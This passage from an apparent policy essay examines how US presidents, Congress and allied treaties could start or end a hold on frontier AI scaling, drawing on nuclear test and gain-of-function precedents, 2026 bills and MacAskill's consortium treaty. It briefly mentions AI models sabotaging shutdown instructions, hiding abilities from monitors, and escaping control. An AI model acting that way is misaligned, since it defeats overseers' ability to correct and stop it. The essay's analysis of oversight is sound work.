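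OpenAI could legally refuse, but two weeks earlier the government had caused a competitor to withdraw two products in one evening. Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. A request backed by such a threat can delay a model as effectively as an order, but courts have no order to review.

The administration's formal policy at the time was Executive Order 14,409, which Trump signed on 2 June. He had called off a signing in May because he worried about slowing American companies, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30.

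Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

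The R Street Institute called the directive to Anthropic the same preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. The criticism is fair politically but weaker legally. Section 3(c) limits only what officials may read into section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing statutory powers intact, so the order did not take away any power that Congress had already granted. Even if Trump had renounced such powers altogether, he or a successor could have revoked the order at any time.

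The public knows little about how the voluntary reviews work. The administration reportedly completed its framework for them in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026). By then the White House had announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented both as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

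### What *Youngstown* allows

Courts judge a president's claim to power mainly by what Congress has said about it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Five years before the seizure, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

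Under Jackson's test, the June directive had strong legal support if export law covered it. Lutnick cited a provision of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, as well as the rule on military and intelligence uses. Mayer Brown explains that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) It also points to opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department told companies that using software remotely was not an export unless they transferred the underlying technology.

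The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether answering a foreign user's question "releases" a model, since the user never sees the weights. The government could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on huge numbers of these answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, found it at least plausible. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

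Export law is a poor tool for putting a hold on scaling, because an American company that trains a model in an American data centre exports nothing unless it gives foreign staff access to the weights. The government could use that exception to disrupt a company that employs many foreign researchers, but a company with enough American staff could carry on.

A president might instead claim an emergency power under the Constitution alone, for instance to stop a model that seemed about to escape. The company would probably obey and then sue. Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April and the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, which was very fast for a case of that importance. An eighteen-day restriction like the one on Anthropic would end before such a ruling, but a president who wanted a hold lasting years would need a sound legal basis. The delay is more dangerous when a president unlawfully orders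 a resumption, because the project might finish training the model before the justices heard the case.

### Making companies work

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down, although some measures might need Congress. One way it mentions to limit the supply of computing power is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The act's main powers allow a president to allocate materials and facilities and to make companies put government orders ahead of other work. In the Lawfare article *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that a law designed for steel mills and tank factories fits AI awkwardly, and that its reach depends on exactly what the government demands.

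The dispute that prompted his article was about making a company do more. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise the country's resources, not to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

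A president could more easily use the Act to end a hold than to impose one, because Congress designed it to increase production. If a contractor stopped training because its staff thought the next model was unsafe, the government could order it to put the training run ahead of its other work. The contractor could object that it had never offered to train such a model for anyone. To impose a hold, a president would have to use the Act indirectly, for example by allocating chips to other uses until too few remained for a large training run. No court has ruled on either use.

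The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* describes discussions among officials about stretching the Act to restore Jensen Huang at the chip company Nvidia. The Act gives the president no say over a private company's personnel, but an administration official suggested that the Act could force Nvidia to shift production. President Biden had used it more modestly, ordering AI companies to report on their training and safety tests. Trump has since revoked that order. From such reports, a government would learn which training runs it might need to stop. The Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, and when Rozenshtein wrote, the latest extension ran through September 2026.

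### Contracts and budgets

When the government pays for a project, the contract may be its simplest source of power. The standard federal stop-work clause lets the official in charge of a contract halt all or part of the work for 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. The official can do this without an emergency or proof that the work is dangerous, but the government normally pays the extra costs.

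But the clause covers only work under that contract, so a company could keep training another model with private money. Its default also suits factories better than frontier AI. If the 90 days run out and the official has neither terminated the work nor agreed with the contractor to extend the halt, the contractor has to resume. Before signing the contract, the government could replace this default with a rule that the halt continues until someone certifies that the contractor has met stated safety conditions.

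Budget law may limit a president's power to prolong a hold inside a public agency. If Congress has provided money for a particular training programme, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 generally forbids the president to withhold it just because he disagrees with the programme. He could propose cancelling the money, but Congress would have to agree.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

President Eisenhower stopped American nuclear tests without asking Congress. In August 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War reported that a monitoring network could detect violations of a test ban. The next day, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union also stopped, while diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva. Any extension would depend on progress in the talks and on inspection. Britain joined the moratorium.

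The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its commitment, but he continued the moratorium and later extended it to the end of 1959. On 29 December 1959 he announced that the country considered itself free to test again and would give notice before doing so, but he did not resume testing. With his approval, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. Officials chose not to count these as tests. The executive had therefore started the moratorium, extended it, and secretly decided what it prohibited.

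Kennedy kept the moratorium when he took office in January 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing, but that summer a panel of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found no urgent need. The Soviet Union then settled the question by resuming its own tests. In July its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his weapons scientists that testing would restart, and he had dismissed a written objection from Andrei Sakharov. The first test took place on 1 September, and more than fifty followed by early November, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off.

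Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961, and the first took place ten days later. He had the formal authority to choose when the United States resumed testing, but in practice the Soviet Union determined the timing by resuming first. The Soviet Union had also prepared during the moratorium, whereas the United States did not begin a major series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. If a president and a rival both hold AI scaling, the president could face the same problem and would need to know whether the rival was preparing to resume.

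### The gain-of-function pause, 2014–17

The Obama administration used funding to pause gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that might make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily, including privately funded ones, which it could not stop by withholding funds.

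The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the research, counted 21 affected projects and let 10 of them go ahead over the next three years. It also paid a consulting firm to study the risks and benefits. A federal advisory board drew on that study for its recommendations in May 2016.

On 9 January 2017, eleven days before Obama left office, the White House science office announced that a department could lift the pause on funding once it had adopted a review process that met the office's guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted one on 19 December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Reviewers would ask, among other things, whether independent experts thought the science was sound, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the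 same question.

Researchers therefore knew in advance what would end the pause, unlike Anthropic in June 2026. But the pause would end once a department created a procedure, whether or not anyone had shown that the experiments had become safer. The same department funded the research and ran the reviews. The public learned from the journal *Science* in February 2019 that it had approved two influenza projects. The department would not release the reviews, saying they contained confidential information about the grants. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new suspension of federally funded gain-of-function research that he considered dangerous, again without a vote in Congress.

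## How a legislature can share in the decision

Congress did not vote on either pause in gain-of-function research, and a president could probably start a short hold on AI scaling without a vote too. But if the president needs Congress to create or fund a consolidated project, legislators can demand a share in later decisions. This would be much harder once the project was running, because the president could veto the change.

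### What Congress can write into law

The strongest tool is the founding statute, the law that creates the project. It could forbid scaling past a stated level until the board has approved a safety case and the assessors have reported to Congress. A president can quickly revoke an executive order, but not a statute. However, legislators would be setting conditions years ahead, for models nobody has built. If they fix the limit as an amount of computing power, better algorithms will make it too loose. They will leave the decision to whoever interprets the law if they write only that scaling must be "safe".

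Congress also controls the money. Federal officials may not spend what Congress has not appropriated, and Congress can use one sentence in a spending bill to forbid them to pay for a training run above a given size. Presidents rarely veto a whole budget over one sentence. But such a restriction usually expires with the year's budget and does not cover a contractor's own funds. A project that sold access to its models could also pay for training out of its revenue, unless the statute sent that revenue to the Treasury. The restriction should apply only to scaling, since cutting off all funds would also stop the pay of the people who guard and study the existing models.

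Reporting duties determine whether Congress can use its other powers in time, though they don't stop scaling by themselves. If the project reports once a year, legislators may learn of a resumption after the training run has finished. A "report and wait" rule avoids this by requiring the project to send Congress its request and the assessors' unedited estimate, then wait a fixed number of days before starting.

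Much of the evidence would be secret, so a small committee with access to classified information would probably have to examine it for the rest of Congress. Congress could also vote on each resumption, and the effect would depend on whether scaling can resume if Congress fails to act.

### The default rule in Congress

Congress would normally approve or block a resumption through a joint resolution, which is in effect a law. Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. If every member votes, an override takes 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives. A veto therefore stands if 34 senators or 146 representatives support the president.

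| Rule in the founding statute | Who can make resumption happen | Who can prolong the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Resumption goes ahead unless a joint resolution blocks it | The president with 34 senators or 146 representatives, or a majority of either chamber | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of both chambers |
| Resumption needs a joint resolution of approval | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of both chambers | The president with 34 senators or 146 representatives, or a majority of either chamber |

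Suppose the president, 40 senators and 180 representatives want to resume scaling, and all the other members think it too dangerous. Under the disapproval rule, the Senate votes 60 to 40 to block it and the House votes 255 to 180. The president vetoes the resolution, the override falls 7 votes short in the Senate and 35 short in the House, and the project resumes scaling. Under the approval rule, the same majorities vote against resuming, and the hold continues.

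The disapproval rule would hardly have restrained any recent president. Since the Senate reached 100 members in 1959, the president's party has always held at least 34 seats, enough to block a two-thirds vote.

The approval rule has the opposite weakness. A president who prefers the hold can veto the resolution even if the assessors, the board and 60 percent of both chambers think a step is safe. The leaders of one chamber can also prolong the hold by never scheduling a vote. A statute can reduce the risk of such delay by guaranteeing a vote within a set time. It should also limit debate in the Senate, where 41 senators can otherwise block most measures by refusing to end discussion. Congress could omit that limit if it wanted resumption to be harder. Either chamber can later change such procedures, because the Constitution lets each make its own rules.

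Approval takes the same votes as repealing the ban on scaling, but the rule adds a timetable and a specific proposal. Without the rule, a Congress that wanted to permit one training run might find it simpler to repeal the whole ban.

Legislators could undo all this by making the hold itself depend on renewal. If the hold lapsed each year unless Congress extended it, either chamber could end it by doing nothing, which would have the same effect as the disapproval rule.

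### Why a simple legislative veto is unavailable

Congress used to get around the president's veto by passing statutes that gave the executive a power but let one or both chambers overrule particular uses of it without sending their decision to the president. By the early 1980s, nearly two hundred statutes contained such legislative vetoes.

*INS v. Chadha* ended the legislative veto in 1983. Jagdish Chadha, a student, had overstayed his visa, and the attorney general had let him remain because deportation would cause extreme hardship. The immigration statute allowed either chamber to reverse such decisions, and in 1975 the House reversed this one. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the House could not do this alone, because when Congress changes someone's legal rights, both chambers must agree and the president must have a chance to veto. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington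 think tank, Congress then rewrote its laws on national emergencies and arms exports to require joint resolutions, which shifted power to the president. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 still contains the old procedure for ordering troops home, but the House warns in its manual that members should read it in light of *Chadha*.

A clause letting the House, the Senate or one of their committees forbid an AI project to resume scaling would almost certainly fail for the same reason. In *Chadha* the justices struck out the legislative veto but left the attorney general's power in place. If a court did the same to an AI statute, the president would keep the power to resume and Congress would lose its check. The drafters could guard against this by stating that the power to resume ends if a court strikes down the check on it.

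*Chadha* does not invalidate the approval rule, because a joint resolution of approval goes to the president like any other bill. Congress may also require the executive to report and wait before acting.

### Emergencies that Congress could not end

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows what happens to a legislative check when the president can veto it. Under many statutes, a president gains extra powers by declaring a national emergency. The *Fact Sheet* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, lists the Act's three original safeguards. Emergencies would expire after a year unless the president renewed them, Congress could end one at any time without the president's signature, and both chambers would regularly consider whether to do so.

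After *Chadha*, Congress had to replace the second safeguard with a joint resolution. In the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), Michael Greene counts 16 resolutions to end an emergency as of February 2025. Only one became law, the 2023 resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, which President Biden signed. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the first veto, which was 38 votes short of the required two thirds.

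Members have had little more success since. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. Ten months later the U.S. House of Representatives passed a separate resolution with the same aim, *H.J. Res. 72* (2026). To end the emergency, both chambers would have had to pass the same resolution and then override a veto. The Senate also refused, by 51 votes to 47, to end another emergency, over energy, according to PolicySoup's *S.J. Res. 71 (119th)*.

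The duty to review emergencies had even less effect. The Act requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" every six months. The Senate's foreign relations committee did so twice, in 1979–80, over the emergency with Iran. Greene found no public record of another such meeting until 2005–06. Members face no penalty if they don't meet, and the emergency continues anyway. Legislators would probably also neglect a duty to review a hold or resumption every six months.

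Some legislators want national emergencies to expire by default instead of continuing. The ARTICLE ONE Act, described in Aftergood's *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (2019), would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), would also require a joint resolution of approval for each renewal.

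That reform would make it harder for a president to abuse emergency powers, but it would also weaken any hold on scaling that relied on them. If the president had stopped scaling by declaring an emergency, one chamber could allow it to resume by letting the deadline pass. A Congress that wanted both protections would have to establish the hold in a separate statute.

### The nuclear test ban of 1992

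Congress once stopped a dangerous weapons activity by statute and set terms for its resumption. In 1992, after Russia and France had suspended their nuclear tests, President George H. W. Bush wanted the United States to continue testing. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached a moratorium to the annual bill that funded energy and water projects. The House accepted the final version by 224 votes to 151, well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so Bush could probably have blocked the moratorium if it had been a separate bill. But the energy and water bill also paid for a huge particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and the presidential election was a month away. He signed the bill on 2 October but objected to the moratorium.

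The law banned all tests until July 1993. After that, it allowed up to 15 tests by the end of September 1996, mainly to check safety features in existing warheads. Before any test, the president had to send Congress a report that included a plan for a worldwide test ban, and then wait 90 days. Congress could reject the report by joint resolution. After September 1996, the United States could not test unless another country did.

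President Clinton never used the permission. In July 1993 he extended the moratorium, and he kept to it even after China tested a weapon that October. The countries negotiating in Geneva completed a test ban treaty in 1996, and Clinton signed it. In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, which lifted the American ban under the terms of the law. The Senate rejected the treaty the following year. No president resumed explosive testing in the next 25 years.

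Because of the statute, Bush's successor started from a policy that Bush had opposed, and would have had to send Congress a plan and defend it before testing again. The end of the Cold War also contributed to what followed, as did the large budgets that the weapons laboratories received to maintain the warheads by computer simulation and other means. Companies and governments might have much stronger reasons to resume AI scaling than the United States had to resume testing.

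The clause about other countries would be risky to copy into an AI statute, because any country could end the American hold by training one large model. India's tests removed the legal ban immediately, though they had little to do with whether American warheads were safe. Training runs are also much harder to detect than nuclear explosions, so a president who wanted to resume could cite a foreign run that nobody outside the government could confirm. Congress could instead name the rivals that matter and require a finding from the assessors before the clause took effect.

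### Slowness, leaks and expertise

Marsh, who thinks Congress should oversee the development of artificial general intelligence, concedes that it moves very slowly. Congress cannot stop a training run overnight, so staff or the president would have to start a hold. A guaranteed timetable removes much of the delay in deciding whether to resume. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has 15 days to report a resolution and the chamber has 3 more to vote. The second chamber gets the same 18 days, and settling any differences between the two versions should take about 12 more, for a total of about 48 days. However, Greene notes that nothing enforces the deadlines and that Congress has never fully used the procedure.

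In the earlier example, a hold had a 5 percent chance each year of collapsing into a race with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. If the risk of resuming stays at 7 percent, waiting 48 days for a vote adds about 0.3 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe, and a two-year deadlock adds about 4 points. On these invented numbers, a slow procedure adds much less risk than a stalemate. Congress could also authorise some steps in advance, as it did with the 15 nuclear tests.

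Legislators who see secret evidence may leak it. In November 1949, while the government was secretly debating the hydrogen bomb, Senator Edwin Johnson, who sat on the committee that oversaw the programme, mentioned on television that American scientists were trying to build a far more powerful weapon. The worst leaks of that period, however, came from Klaus Fuchs and others inside the laboratories, whom congressional secrecy rules could not have stopped. Showing the evidence only to a small committee reduces the danger, but hundreds of other members must then vote largely on that committee's word. The committee could publish an unclassified summary and its own vote, so that the other members would at least know whether those who had seen the evidence agreed.

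Few members understand the technology, and Marsh finds the existing committees too large and overburdened to specialise in it. Members would not have to judge a safety case themselves if they could question the assessors directly and employ technical staff. Congress had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it stopped funding the office. Members are also better placed than engineers to judge how much risk the public should bear. Marsh adds that Congress includes people with many different values and changes more gradually than the White House, where one election can replace an administration's priorities.

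### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had a specialised committee with access to nuclear secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977. Some scholars consider it the most powerful committee in American history. Its 18 members came from both chambers, and it had exclusive authority over bills on civilian and military nuclear power. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could handle legislation.

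The influence of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came largely from information. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and its members saw secret data that other committees could not. From 1954, some decisions, including agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries, could take effect only after they had been before the committee for a set period.

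The committee was effective, but it rarely slowed nuclear development. One observer credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with almost all the progress in civilian nuclear power. Truman made the decision on the bomb, although McMahon, the committee's chairman, had lobbied for it. Members who spent years on nuclear energy tended to believe in it, and those who might have objected lacked the data to argue with them.

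By the 1970s critics complained that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee. Congress had already split up the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason, and in 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among other committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested a similar joint committee to oversee intelligence, but the Senate left it out of its reforms that October.

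A committee on AI could become just as attached to its project. Congress could limit how long members serve on it, give the opposition party's members their own staff and the right to call the assessors, and keep the approval vote in the full chambers. The Congressional Research Service found that the atomic committee grew powerful more through personalities and circumstances than by design, so copying its statute might not make a new committee as influential.

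Marsh's proposed Joint Select Committee on AGI would be much weaker, with no power to stop or resume anything. It would be small and last two years. With help from specialist staff, its members could hold hearings, subpoena company leaders and see confidential information. The committee could prepare Congress to write a founding statute, which would be difficult to do well in the weeks after an emergency.

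### Bills and blueprints of 2026

Pressure for a way to slow AI development grew inside the industry during 2026. In July, as Perez recounts, 1,293 employees of frontier companies signed a statement calling for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints on capability, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay the same day. Unlike these employees and executives, Congress could bind competing companies, and several bills and proposals suggest how.

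| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Who could lift it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Select Committee on AGI | Nobody | Nobody | Proposed in a blog post |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | The secretary or a court | Introduced July 2026 |
| Data center moratorium | Congress, by passing the bill | Congress, by a new law | Introduced March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by passing the bill | A new department for the pause, Congress for the ban | Introduced September 2026 |
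| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody outside the company | The company | Company proposal, June 2026 |

The three bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

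The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The stop therefore continues by default, which makes sense in an emergency. But the order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. Congress would receive a report but have no vote.

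The bill would also be poorly suited to a consolidated project. It applies to organisations that offer a model to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a project that used its models only inside the government would not be covered unless the secretary widened the definition. The shutdown powers it lists concern the use of a model and don't mention training. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test.

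Senator Sanders has introduced two bills with different rules for ending a halt. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws that expressly ended the moratorium and met a list of conditions, such as federal approval of AI products before release and protection for workers. This is a simple approval rule. The conditions would matter politically but have little legal force, because a later Congress could repeal them. Companies could also keep training larger models in their existing data centres.

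His second bill, with Representative Greg Casar, goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. The pause would end once a new cabinet department was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

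Congress would thus start the pause, and the department would end it. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules. The gain-of-function pause of 2014 had the same weakness, since it ended once officials had set up a procedure.

Only another law could lift the permanent ban. The ban's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human abilities across a wide range of tasks, so the models that do the alignment research during the final hold in *AI 2040* would be illegal. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

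OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development. But the procedure it proposes leaves the decision with the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

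Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects most strongly to that last rule because it would give developers automatic permission when the evaluators were overloaded. Suppose one team needs 20 days for each model and the deadline is 30 days. If two companies submit models on the same day, the team finishes the second on day 40, ten days after its developer was free to release it. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, and two more weeks would be enough in this example. She accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason to avoid giving one government office a veto over releases, but points out that disclosure and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe. She also notes that eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

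A missed evaluation deadline would be more dangerous in a consolidated project, where the government might control both the developer and the evaluators. It could get its model through by keeping the evaluators too short of staff to finish on time. If approval required a finished evaluation, the government would have a reason to hire more evaluators.

### A parliament with no veto to overcome

Germany has an approval rule without a presidential veto. Since a Constitutional Court ruling in 1994, the government has needed the consent of the parliament, the Bundestag, to send armed forces into operations abroad. Each request has to state the mission's purpose, area, maximum number of troops, cost and duration. Members can accept or reject the request by majority vote but cannot amend it. If lives are in immediate danger, the government may send troops first, but it has to bring them home if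 the Bundestag then refuses consent. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later.

A legislature could approve individual scaling steps in much the same way, stating the model, purpose and limit for each. The emergency exception would work less well for AI, because a government can recall troops more reliably than it can undo the training of a model that has escaped its control.

A German chancellor's coalition normally has a majority in the Bundestag, so the chancellor does not need a veto to get past it. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder faced a revolt in his coalition over sending troops to support the American-led campaign after the 11 September attacks. He combined the decision with a vote of confidence and won with 336 votes, two more than he needed. Several members who opposed the deployment voted for it to keep the government in office. A chancellor who wanted to resume scaling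 could also combine that decision with a vote of confidence.

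## Votes and vetoes for allied states

A vote in Congress or the Bundestag binds only one government. If the United States ran a consolidated project alone, the Dutch and Japanese governments might control essential supplies and still have no say in when the project resumed scaling. A consortium would give them a say, but its rules would determine whether they could stop the leading member or only advise it.

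### What allies can offer or withhold

The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for communications satellites in the 1960s. Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill make this point in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan play roles in the chip industry that no other company can currently fill. Many of the best researchers are not American, and some might prefer to work for a project that several governments oversee.

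Allies also have money. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill projects that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, a sum that even the US government might struggle to pay alone. He writes that if the United States refused to share control, allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus.

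He thinks allies would make such threats more readily if their leaders expected AI to improve itself very quickly, because a country left outside the project might then lose all its power. If leaders expected AI to matter only as much as electricity did, sharing the cost would be a stronger reason to cooperate. An American government might also want partners who could restrain a later president.

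The United States also has strong reasons to refuse allies a vote. Adding governments would slow decisions and make secrets harder to keep. AI has far more military uses than communications satellites had, and American law restricts the sharing of military technology even with allies. The United States could also buy chips from allied countries and hire their researchers without giving their governments a vote.

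Allied leverage may not last. Hadshar and MacAskill note that American dependence on allies could end once the United States has its own chip industry or owns enough chips. A hold lasting several years would give it time to acquire both, so allies might have the least leverage when the vote on resumption came. They would do better to secure their voting rights before the project starts than to rely on renegotiating them later.

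### MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill has written a plain-English treaty for a consortium he calls "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite network. Its members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He wants the project to get far enough ahead of its rivals to be able to slow down or stop, and thinks even pauses of a few months could be very valuable.

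He favours such a project only tentatively and expects to be wrong about many of the details. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

MacAskill's proposed treaty has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, so Taiwan would have no founder's vote, though it has perhaps the most leverage over chips of any government.

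Votes follow equity, meaning shares in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or tried to train very large models without permission. It receives some of the reserved 10 percent whether or not it joins. The treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that stay outside may have shares but no votes.

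MacAskill prefers weighted votes to one vote per country partly because the United States would be more likely to accept them. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he also argues that equal votes would give each person in about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times the influence of each American. He would fix the weights in advance, because if votes followed population, a country with advanced AI might gain power by creating vast numbers of digital citizens.

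### What the shares add up to

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. If every share votes, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision even if all the other shareholders oppose it.

The founders could reach two thirds on their own only by voting together. The eight allies hold an average of 1.9 percent each, so if one average-sized ally defected, the rest would need outside support. But even if all eight voted no, the United States could reach two thirds with 15 of the 33 percentage points held by non-founders.

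The United States could need even less help, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. Its 52% of the equity would give it two thirds of the vote if another 22% carried no votes (52 ÷ 78), and companies could buy up to 23%. If the 10% reserved for countries in good standing also carried no votes, companies would have to buy only 12%.

The United States might start with a two-thirds majority. The project would sell the last 23 percent of its shares in stages, and the treaty doesn't specify whether unsold shares count towards the total. If they don't, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes on the first day, or about 67.5 percent.

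MacAskill's summary includes a rule that would prevent this by also requiring at least two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. Six of the nine would have to vote yes, so any four could block a decision, even if they held only 7.5 percent of the equity between them. But the draft treaty omits this rule. If governments signed it as he wrote it, allies might have no way to block a major decision that the United States supported.

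The missing rule matters for safety as well as for fairness between countries. Suppose each founder, like each member of the seven-person board in the earlier example, independently misjudges a proposed scaling step 30 percent of the time. The table excludes non-founders' votes.

| Who must agree to a step | Unsafe step approved | Safe step approved |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 30% | 70% |
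| The United States and at least five other founders | 1.7% | 56% |
| All nine founders | 0.002% | 4% |

Requiring approval from six of the nine founders, including the United States, would prevent most wrong approvals and still allow more than half of safe steps. Requiring approval from all nine would make the hold almost permanent.

Governments could all make the same mistake, just as board members could, for instance if they all relied on test results from an American contractor. To get most of the benefit of multiple votes, allies would need their own assessors with direct access to the models. A government might also use its vote for purposes unrelated to safety, such as withholding consent until the United States dropped a tariff.

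### Resumption is missing from the treaty

The treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including choosing the company that develops the models, setting limits on the goals it may give them, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Resuming training after a hold is not on the list, and decisions not on the list need only a simple majority. The United States could therefore resume scaling over the objections of every other member, although it would need wider support to deploy the new model.

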